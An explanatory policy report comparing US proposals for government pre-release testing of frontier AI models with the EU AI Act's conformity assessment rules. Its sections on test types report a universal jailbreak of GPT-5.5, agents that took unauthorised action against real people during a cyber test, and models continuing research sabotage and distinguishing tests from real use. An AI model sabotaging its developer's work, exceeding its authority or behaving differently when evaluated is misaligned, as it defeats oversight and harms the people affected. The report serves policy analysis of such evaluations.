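# Government Evaluation of AI Models Before Release: The EU AI Act and the U.S. Trigger-Based Approach

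## What it means for a government to evaluate an AI model before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour before its developer releases it to outside users. Developers run most of these tests, but since late 2023 government bodies have also run some, mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments are interested mainly because of national security. A model that can find software flaws can help attackers as well as the people who fix them, and governments have a similar worry about biological and chemical weapons.

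Neither the European Union nor the United States requires government approval of every frontier model before release. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers, who do much of the testing themselves and answer to a regulator. In the United States, government testing of frontier models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review for some models and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". People disagree about whether either government should go further by having a public body test models before release, which models it should test, and what power it should have to stop a release.

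### Models, products and release

A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers (the weights), that turns an input into an output. A product is what a company builds around the model: a chat window, standing instructions, filters that screen requests, tools such as a web browser, and permission to use them. Many products can share one model. The same model can answer homework questions in a chat application and run commands on a user's computer through a coding tool, where a mistake causes different damage. Testing the model alone will therefore miss some dangers of the products, and a regulator can learn little about one product from a clean result for another.

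The EU Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. Other definitions cover both. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, includes both models and the agents built on them in "frontier AI". Agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. The report argues that new capabilities increasingly come from the combination of a model, its tools and its surroundings.

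Release can also happen in stages. A developer may first give access to a few partners, then sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, and later publish the weights for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Publishing the weights matters most to a tester, because a company can patch or withdraw a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. EU law calls first making a product or model available in the Union "placing on the market".

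Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Frontier companies increasingly use their models for research and development, including safety research, so a check that applies only at release can come after a long period of internal use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026 took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the institute concluded that harm can come from capable agents working inside a research setting as well as from people who misuse a public model.

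### The government bodies and how they came to test models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one of three public bodies that recur in the debate, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the U.S. Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That title is the centre's new name, adopted by November 2026; its earlier agreements and test reports use the name CAISI.

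The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and may evaluate a model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before and after release with the developers' cooperation, but it has no legal power to block a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the budget of CAISI, UK AISI's US counterpart, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

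The first U.S. rules required companies to report on their models but not to get approval for them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, puts GPT-4 at a fifth of that. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) says companies had to notify the government of large training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of their own safety tests. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and late that year the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. President Trump revoked the Biden order on the first day of his new administration, in January 2025, and that June NIST (2025) announced that the Commerce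 Department was turning the U.S. AI Safety Institute into CAISI. But in May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described reports that the White House was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the U.S. medicines regulator, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order that followed in June was still voluntary. Even so, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, calls it "a notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow AI down.

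### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. Evaluators set it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, and count the successes. They want to know the upper limit of its ability, so they prefer a model that won't refuse. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In the days between Kimi K3's first release and the planned publication of its weights, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested its hacking skills together. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the latest frontier models in that field. Scores also depend on the effort put into the test. AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study in which raising the cap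 on the computing power an agent could use changed its measured ability, so a low score may partly reflect a low cap.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold up under attack. These protections include training the model to refuse certain requests and filters that catch what the training misses. Testers look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets around the safety rules in general. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI researchers testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 developed one in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test set. Six hours of expert work is poor protection against a serious attacker, but earlier models took less time to break. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed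 to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. Every system tested could still be bypassed somehow, so the result of a safeguard test is mainly an estimate of how much effort a bypass takes.

In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the finding, and UK AISI could not confirm how effective the final safeguards were because of a configuration problem in what OpenAI had deployed. Evaluators can measure capability on an early version of a model, weeks before the safeguards are ready. But they can only test the safeguards properly on a version very close to the finished release, when the developer has the least time to spare.

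Behaviour tests check whether a model, when left to act, will do something harmful that nobody asked for. A model may well be capable of an attack that it never attempts. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on four Claude models from Anthropic, including pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The researchers used 297 scenarios to simulate each model working as a research agent inside an AI company, and checked the records for sabotage. They found no case of a model starting any. They then gave the models a work history in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6, the two older models, and 0% for Opus 4.7.

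I would not read much reassurance into the zero.

All four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the researchers prompted them to. A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test. The institute cautions about this and adds that its scenarios cover only a limited range of misbehaviour.

The three results can indicate different levels of risk. A weak model poses little danger even if its safeguards are poor. A very capable model with excellent filters against public misuse may still act badly inside the company that built it, where those filters may not be running.

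### Four choices that define a scheme

Anyone designing a scheme to evaluate AI models has to decide which models it covers, who tests them, when they are tested, and what happens if a model does badly. Schemes with similar names often differ on all four points.

Whether a model is covered depends on a trigger, which is a condition, such as training compute, a test result or an incident, that brings the model under an evaluation duty or request. Compute is a popular stand-in for capability because developers know the figure in advance. Belfield concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even deploying it.

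The tester may be a government body, an independent organisation, or the developer under rules that a regulator enforces. Government staff can bring classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company lacks. The developer knows its model best but also has the most to gain from a good result. An evaluation can take place before training starts, during training, just before release or afterwards, and a scheme may require testing at several of these stages. CAISI's agreements provide for testing both before and after release.

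A bad result can have four consequences. The government may only learn from it, advise the developer, delay the release while someone fixes the problem, or block the release. The table applies the four choices to the revoked U.S. order, current British practice, and the "release gate" that Belfield describes as a possible later stage of regulation.

| | U.S. order of 2023 | UK voluntary testing | Release gate (Belfield) |
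|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Those that developers agree to share | Potentially high-risk frontier models |
| Who tests | The developer, which reports its results | UK AISI | Independent bodies, such as government institutes |
| When | During development, with reports to the government | Before and after release | Before release |
| After a bad result | The government knows, but has no power under the order to stop release | UK AISI advises and the developer decides | A regulator can demand more tests or safeguards, or withhold permission |

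How much an advisory scheme can achieve depends partly on who sees the results, because publicity is one of the few forms of pressure left to a government that can't stop a release. CAISI published its assessments of several models up to the summer of 2026, but ABC News reports that by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped. It still publishes guidance on methods, including a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from a model's help. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

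A law can make testing mandatory and still leave the decision to release with the developer. Britain could adopt such a law. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A statute that only required developers to hand over their models would change the first row of the table but not the last. Release approval, which bars the release of any covered model until an authority has cleared it, is a much larger step.

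## The case for requiring a government evaluation of every frontier model

The case for release approval starts with harm to people who have no contract with the developer. A developer and its customers can settle many risks by contract, such as wrong answers or lost files. But if an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital never agreed to that risk. It could sue, but the damage from a very serious attack might exceed everything the developer owns, and a developer that couldn't pay for the damage has too little reason to prevent it. Someone therefore needs to test for such dangers before release, though this argument doesn't settle whether that should be the government.

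Developers also know far more about their models than outsiders do. They choose the tests, see the failures and decide what to publish. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations complained that people outside the companies, including members of Congress, can't properly judge what the models can do (ARI, 2026). The models therefore need an independent tester, which could be a university or a private auditor.

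The argument for having the government test models rests mostly on its access to classified information. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants evaluators to consult the intelligence agencies and other bodies that hold such information. An outside company can measure how well a model writes ordinary attack code, but it can't easily judge whether an answer about a weapon supplies a missing detail that the government has kept secret. For dangers that don't depend on secrets, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research, government staff have no obvious advantage over outside researchers.

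Competition is the reason for making the tests compulsory, because a developer that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, who asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. If the same rule binds every rival, each loses less by being cautious, although a U.S. law can bind only developers that do business in the United States. Sexton accepts that most labs cooperate with the government today, but objects that a voluntary system lets them stop at any time.

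### Releases that nobody can undo

If developers could always withdraw a bad model, the government could wait for evidence of harm and then act. It did something similar on June 12, 2026, when it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Sexton, the directive effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. An order to one company was enough because users reached Fable 5 through servers they didn't control. The government later lifted the restrictions.

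No such order would work on published weights, because downloaded copies are on other people's machines, often in other countries. The filters that screen requests run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the downloaded file. The model's trained refusals are, but anyone with the weights, some skill and modest computing power can train them away. The developer also can't see how people use the copies, so it may never learn of misuse. Once the weights are published, a test can only warn potential victims, so it has to happen earlier to change the outcome. The British and American evaluators examined Kimi K3 in the last few days before publication.

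This is the best argument for a power to block a release, because an advisory finding leaves an irreversible decision with a developer under pressure to go ahead. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because an authority that can suspend access quickly may not need to approve the release first. Some harm would still happen before anyone intervened, and withdrawing the model wouldn't undo a data theft.

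Even for open weights, blocking a release does less good once someone else has published an equally capable model. A block also hurts researchers, who use published weights to study how models work, and businesses, which use them to keep private data on their own machines. A block that lasts only until the developer fixes a specific problem is easier to defend than a permanent one.

Sexton wants a mandate to cover every frontier model, partly for the sake of equal treatment, though the arguments so far might suggest covering only open-weight models. Officials moved against Fable 5 after another company reported a jailbreak to them, without a systematic finding that the model was riskier than its rivals. The government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in capability, though UK AISI's testers broke its safeguards too. Five Democratic senators made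 a related complaint in August. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes their letter, which asked the administration to explain its unpredictable oversight and its standards for judging national security risk.

One argument for mandatory review is that the U.S. government already has a veto over AI releases and uses it without rules, so requiring a review would make that power more predictable. This is a persuasive argument for a written procedure, but a weaker one for applying it to every frontier model, since a published trigger that applied equally to all companies would also prevent favouritism.

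### Who would test, and who would decide

Sexton wants a model that fails the review to be kept from public release. The requirement would apply to any lab releasing a frontier model in the United States. Both the scale of training and the model's capability would determine whether it counts as frontier. The memo names two candidates to conduct the review but does not choose between them.

The obvious candidate to run the evaluations is CAISI, which already tests models and sits in the same department as the officials who run export controls. It could use classified information more easily than a private firm could. But new frontier models appear every few months, and Sexton admits that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act. The memo cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Putting the decision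 inside the executive branch would also let a future White House block a model for reasons other than safety. Sexton would give CAISI at least $100 million a year whichever evaluator Congress chose.

The alternative is to use private auditors, called independent verification organisations, which the government would license and AI companies would pay. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have made them central to their FRONTIER Act. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Private auditors might be quicker and harder for politicians to pressure, but they might also approve whatever their clients send them. Sexton's main criticism is that the bill doesn't require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether to block a model.

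In their letter, ARI and its allies instead emphasize binding safety standards written by the government and mandatory, independent audits. The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, and the Institute for Family Studies. They don't ask for government staff to do the auditing or for an authority to clear each release, and "enforceable" standards could mean fines as easily as a ban. They go further than the memo in wanting more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment, because of that summer's incidents with AI agents, while Sexton's compulsory decision comes when a model is about to reach the public. They also want Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws.

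Two of the main arguments for a mandate stop short of requiring a public body to test every frontier model itself. A Senate bill from December 2024 came closer. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, it would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks, and banned the deployment of risky ones. That bill is dead, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a new draft to include the power to block models.

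### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* points to two reasons for choosing that department: its experience in national security research and its supercomputers, which are among the most capable in the world.

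The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by a joint resolution that became law, so the department couldn't quickly extend the bill to a dangerous model below the threshold. The bill's duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use. That could include a company that makes large changes to somebody else's open-weight model. The duties begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, because that is enough to make it a covered developer.

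A covered developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over what the department requests, which can include the code, the training data, the weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training. The department would then offer tests, some of them classified, to estimate how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers a lot for one programme to test, including loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, deception of the people in charge of the system, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Testers would have to attack a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks they expected in real life. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks.

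Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and "deploy" expressly includes an open-source release. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no maximum.

Under the Senate bill, a developer must participate in the Energy Department's program and supply what the department requests to release a model lawfully. The bill sets no passing score and doesn't let the secretary refuse a release because of a bad result, so a model could do badly in every test and still go on sale. The bill doesn't define "participate", so the department might insist that a developer wait for the tests to finish, but a developer that waited would then have met the requirement. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* describes systems as sidelined until the developer has shown that its product complies, and Biometric Update writes of "pre-market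 approvals". Both descriptions are stricter than the bill's wording supports.

The bill is closer to a compulsory research programme than to a licensing system, though it could lead to licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent form of federal oversight, including certification and licensing requirements based on the test results, and update its advice every year. It would also have to propose options, including nationalisation, for dealing with artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks and could escape human control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

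The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no further action as of June 2026. In September the sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

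### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed two testing bills in 2026. The July bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would combine mandatory government tests of the most advanced models with voluntary incident reports, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Developers would have to give these models' weights to the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* says developers that fail to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available.

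The text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs very well, or could do so after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Defining models by capability fits the law's purpose better than using a compute figure, but someone may have to test a model to find out whether the law requires an evaluation.

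On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass a shorter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call reports that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

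UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, which suggests that 45 days is enough for some demanding tests. It may not be enough for the developer to fix the problems the board finds and for the board to check the fixes. The board could also spend much of the period testing safeguards that were about to change. Access alone wouldn't let the board stop a release. It would also need to write a standard that models had to meet before release and have the means to enforce it.

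The incident deadlines fill a gap in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has no standing system for reporting incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted by Biometric Update, says testing before release is important but "not enough". He wants developers to report harmful events so that the government can learn as the technology changes.

Warner had requested unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, partly because he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much power. His objection blocked the bill, so nobody knows how a full vote would have gone. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to continue but expected Congress to stay away until after the November elections. Hawley, whose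 own bill went to Cruz's committee, argued for mandatory testing in *The Washington Post* on the day of the objection.

### The comparison with drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Sexton says the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator tests some of them later and can order a recall. Medicines and nuclear plants do need permission first, as do aircraft.

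A company that wants to sell a new drug has to convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The company normally begins with laboratory and animal studies, moves on to small trials in people, and then runs larger trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The law requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its side effects.

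An aircraft maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets published standards. An airliner's structure must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. FAA guidance sets a maximum probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would destroy the aircraft. Engineers calculate a design's probability of such failures from the failure rates of its parts and the ways in which failures can combine. An applicant for a nuclear reactor licence analyses how the reactor would respond to specified accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. For common water-cooled reactors, the rules set numerical limits, including a maximum of about 1,200°C for the metal casing around the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must then find reasonable assurance that the public has adequate protection.

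In all three industries the applicant produces most of the evidence and the regulator judges it. The comparison therefore supports putting the burden of proof on the developer and giving a regulator the power to refuse approval, but it gives little support to having government staff run the tests. The aircraft example is also a reason for caution about private auditors. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and Congress tightened the rules on this after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but they couldn't withdraw an AI model from use after its weights were published. In this respect the argument for a check before release is stronger for AI than for aircraft.

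In other respects it is weaker. AI evaluators have no target comparable to the one-in-a-billion figure. They can count how many simulated attacks a model completes, but to turn that count into a probability of real damage, they would have to guess who will use the model, how well the targets will defend themselves, and what else the attackers could have used. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

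Models also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner design can stay in service for decades, and its maker needs approval for significant changes. Requiring new approval for every update to a model would delay dangerous changes, but it would also delay fixes, such as OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards. If the law ignored updates, a developer could add powerful tools to a model after it had passed. The range of uses is another problem. Drug trials have to address a named condition, even though doctors may prescribe the drug for others. A general-purpose model has no list of named uses to test, and its customers keep finding new ones.

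Advocates can address the range of uses by narrowing the scope of the review. Sexton's review would look for catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks, and leave ordinary mistakes to others. To handle updates, the memo proposes evaluations throughout development and after release, with time limits on any decision to block a model. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first, much as only a few people take a drug in early trials while researchers are still learning about its effects.

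The lack of a standard is a harder objection to answer. The Hawley–Blumenthal approach is to start testing and let Congress write the standards from the results. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could generally go ahead after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Congress did not require the agency's explicit approval, or proof that a drug worked, until 1962. The original 60-day wait is much closer to Warner's 45 days than to modern drug approval, and the FDA began using it long before clinical trials took their present form.

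The FDA did have that right to object, though, and everyone could recognise poisoning as a reason to use it. An AI authority with the power to block a release would need similarly clear grounds, written down before the first difficult case. Otherwise officials would decide model by model what counted as too dangerous, which is Sexton's complaint about the treatment of Fable 5.

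## The EU approach to high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act sets out grounds for keeping an AI product off the market, but they depend on the product's intended use, and being a frontier model is not one of them. A company that wants to sell a "high-risk" system in the Union must first show that the system meets a set of legal requirements, a process the Act calls conformity assessment. For most uses on the Act's list, the company does the assessment itself. For biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices, an independent testing organisation often does it. Public authorities do it only in rare cases.

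No company has to carry out these assessments yet. The original law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, would have required the first of them from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect a week earlier and moved the start to December 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) merges the two laws into one text.

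The Act puts most of the duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. These duties also apply to a company that builds a high-risk system for its own use, so an employer can't avoid them by developing a hiring tool in-house.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The list covers only certain uses in each area. It includes scoring people's creditworthiness, for example, but not detecting financial fraud. The Commission can add a use within these areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed, but adding a ninth area would require a new law.

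Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it could rank job applicants. A company that turns the chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of that tool and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then help the company with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

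AI in a regulated product can also be high-risk. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment before sale. A safety component is a part meant to prevent harm, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The Omnibus excludes software that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that detects a person in a lift's closing doors would count, but software that decides where an idle lift should wait probably would not.

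Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, and the same is now true of machinery. The EU instead writes similar requirements into the laws for those products. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the change for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor.

The main exemption covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for a later assessment. A program that sorts applications by date might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people by using their personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or performance at work.

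The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It has to record its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. Before the Omnibus, the entry would have included a short summary of those reasons. Now it only has to name the condition the provider relies on, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim.

### What the provider has to do

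The provider starts managing risk during development. It identifies how the system could harm people's health, safety or rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduces those risks until it judges the remainder acceptable. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act gives no numerical thresholds, so two companies selling similar systems could set different ones.

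Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. It must also consider where customers will use the system, because a tool trained on job applications from one country may work badly in another.

The provider needs a technical file that explains how it built the system, what data it used and how well the system works, including for particular groups of people. The file includes signed and dated test reports. The system must automatically log its operation, and customers must get instructions that describe the system's known limits.

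Human oversight means that the people in charge of a system can understand its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera images, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

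The system must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and withstand errors and attacks, such as tampering with its training data. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for things like testing, handling changes and reporting serious incidents.

Once the system has passed its conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, takes sole responsibility for that declaration and keeps it for ten years. The provider also adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and phone chargers sold in Europe. Finally, the provider registers most Annex III systems in the EU database before sale. Entries for police and border systems go into a section the public can't see, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers.

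### Who does the assessment

An internal check requires no review by anyone outside the company before the sale. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, compares the technical file with the requirements, and makes sure that the file matches how it developed the AI system and plans to monitor it.

The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU member state. Notified bodies are usually private companies, such as Germany's TÜV testing firms, rather than government agencies. The provider normally chooses the body and pays its fees. The body can't have a stake in the system or sell the provider advice. The Commission and other member states can object to its designation.

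The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which check each system needs. Much depends on harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, exams and credit scoring | The provider |
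| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in a product under Annex I, such as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the rules for that product |

A notified body can examine the training data, demand more tests or run its own. If nothing else settles whether the system complies, it can get access to the trained model, including its parameters. If it refuses a certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system. For a small group of products, this amounts to release approval by a private organisation. Sexton's memo would give that role to a government agency or a licensed auditor. The provider can appeal, but it can't hide the refusal from a more lenient body, because notified bodies have to tell each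 other about refusals.

A public authority has a direct role in two situations. First, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body when a biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution needs outside assessment. Second, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, including some that companies build on their own general-purpose models. But the Commission must have notified bodies do the testing, so government staff wouldn't normally run these tests.

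### A hiring tool and a medical scanner

Suppose a company plans to sell software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the exemption doesn't apply because the software profiles applicants. The company might find that its training data contains few older applicants, collect more, and set a limit on how much the error rate may differ between age groups. It tests the software against that limit, completes the technical file and makes sure recruiters can overrule a ranking. Then it checks for itself that the software meets the requirements, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the software. An employer that uses the software must tell applicants about it. No official or outside tester has to see the software before it goes on sale, though an authority can demand the file later.

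EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that looks for tumours in medical scans, and the AI Act adds its own requirements to the same assessment. The manufacturer can put the documentation for both laws in a single technical file. If the manufacturer tested the software only on scans from new machines, the notified body might ask for further tests on scans from older ones. If the training data fails the Act's requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the system before applying again.

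The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a system. This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. The hiring company could fix a display error without a new assessment. It would need one if it began selling the tool for deciding promotions, or if an unplanned switch to another underlying model raised the error rate for some applicants.

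For systems that continue to learn after sale, the provider can describe future changes in the documentation for the original assessment and make them later without a new one. This partly addresses the concern that approval rules would delay fixes. It works best when the provider can predict what a change will do, which is much easier for software that reads medical scans than for a new version of a frontier model.

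### The case for rules that follow use

According to the European Parliament research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Rules based on a system's use can cover a lender's credit-scoring tool without covering an advertising tool built on the same model. They also give evaluators something specific to test, such as how often a hiring tool misjudges applicants.

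The drafters also wanted to build on product-safety law. European manufacturers have worked with technical files, notified bodies and CE marks for decades, and a company with these procedures can add the AI checks to them. The Omnibus describes the Act as complementing the existing product rules by covering risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

This approach doesn't cover the dangers central to the American debate. A model's ability to break into hospital computer systems doesn't make it high-risk under these rules, because no developer sells a model for that purpose. The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which are meant to deal with that problem. The high-risk rules are a useful precedent for assessing products, but they offer little guidance on how to test a frontier model.

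### Self-assessment, late standards and cost

One criticism is that most providers will assess themselves. A company that chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and signs the declaration has a strong incentive to find that its product passes. Mistakes may also be hard to see from outside, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the system ranked them unfairly.

The drafters argue in the Act's preamble that professional certifiers had experience of product safety but faced different kinds of risk here, so the law should limit outside assessment at first. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses, but must first consider how well internal checks are working and whether there are enough notified bodies. Providers also face inspections after sale, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the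 high-risk rules. These penalties will deter companies only if national authorities look for violations, and many countries were late in setting them up.

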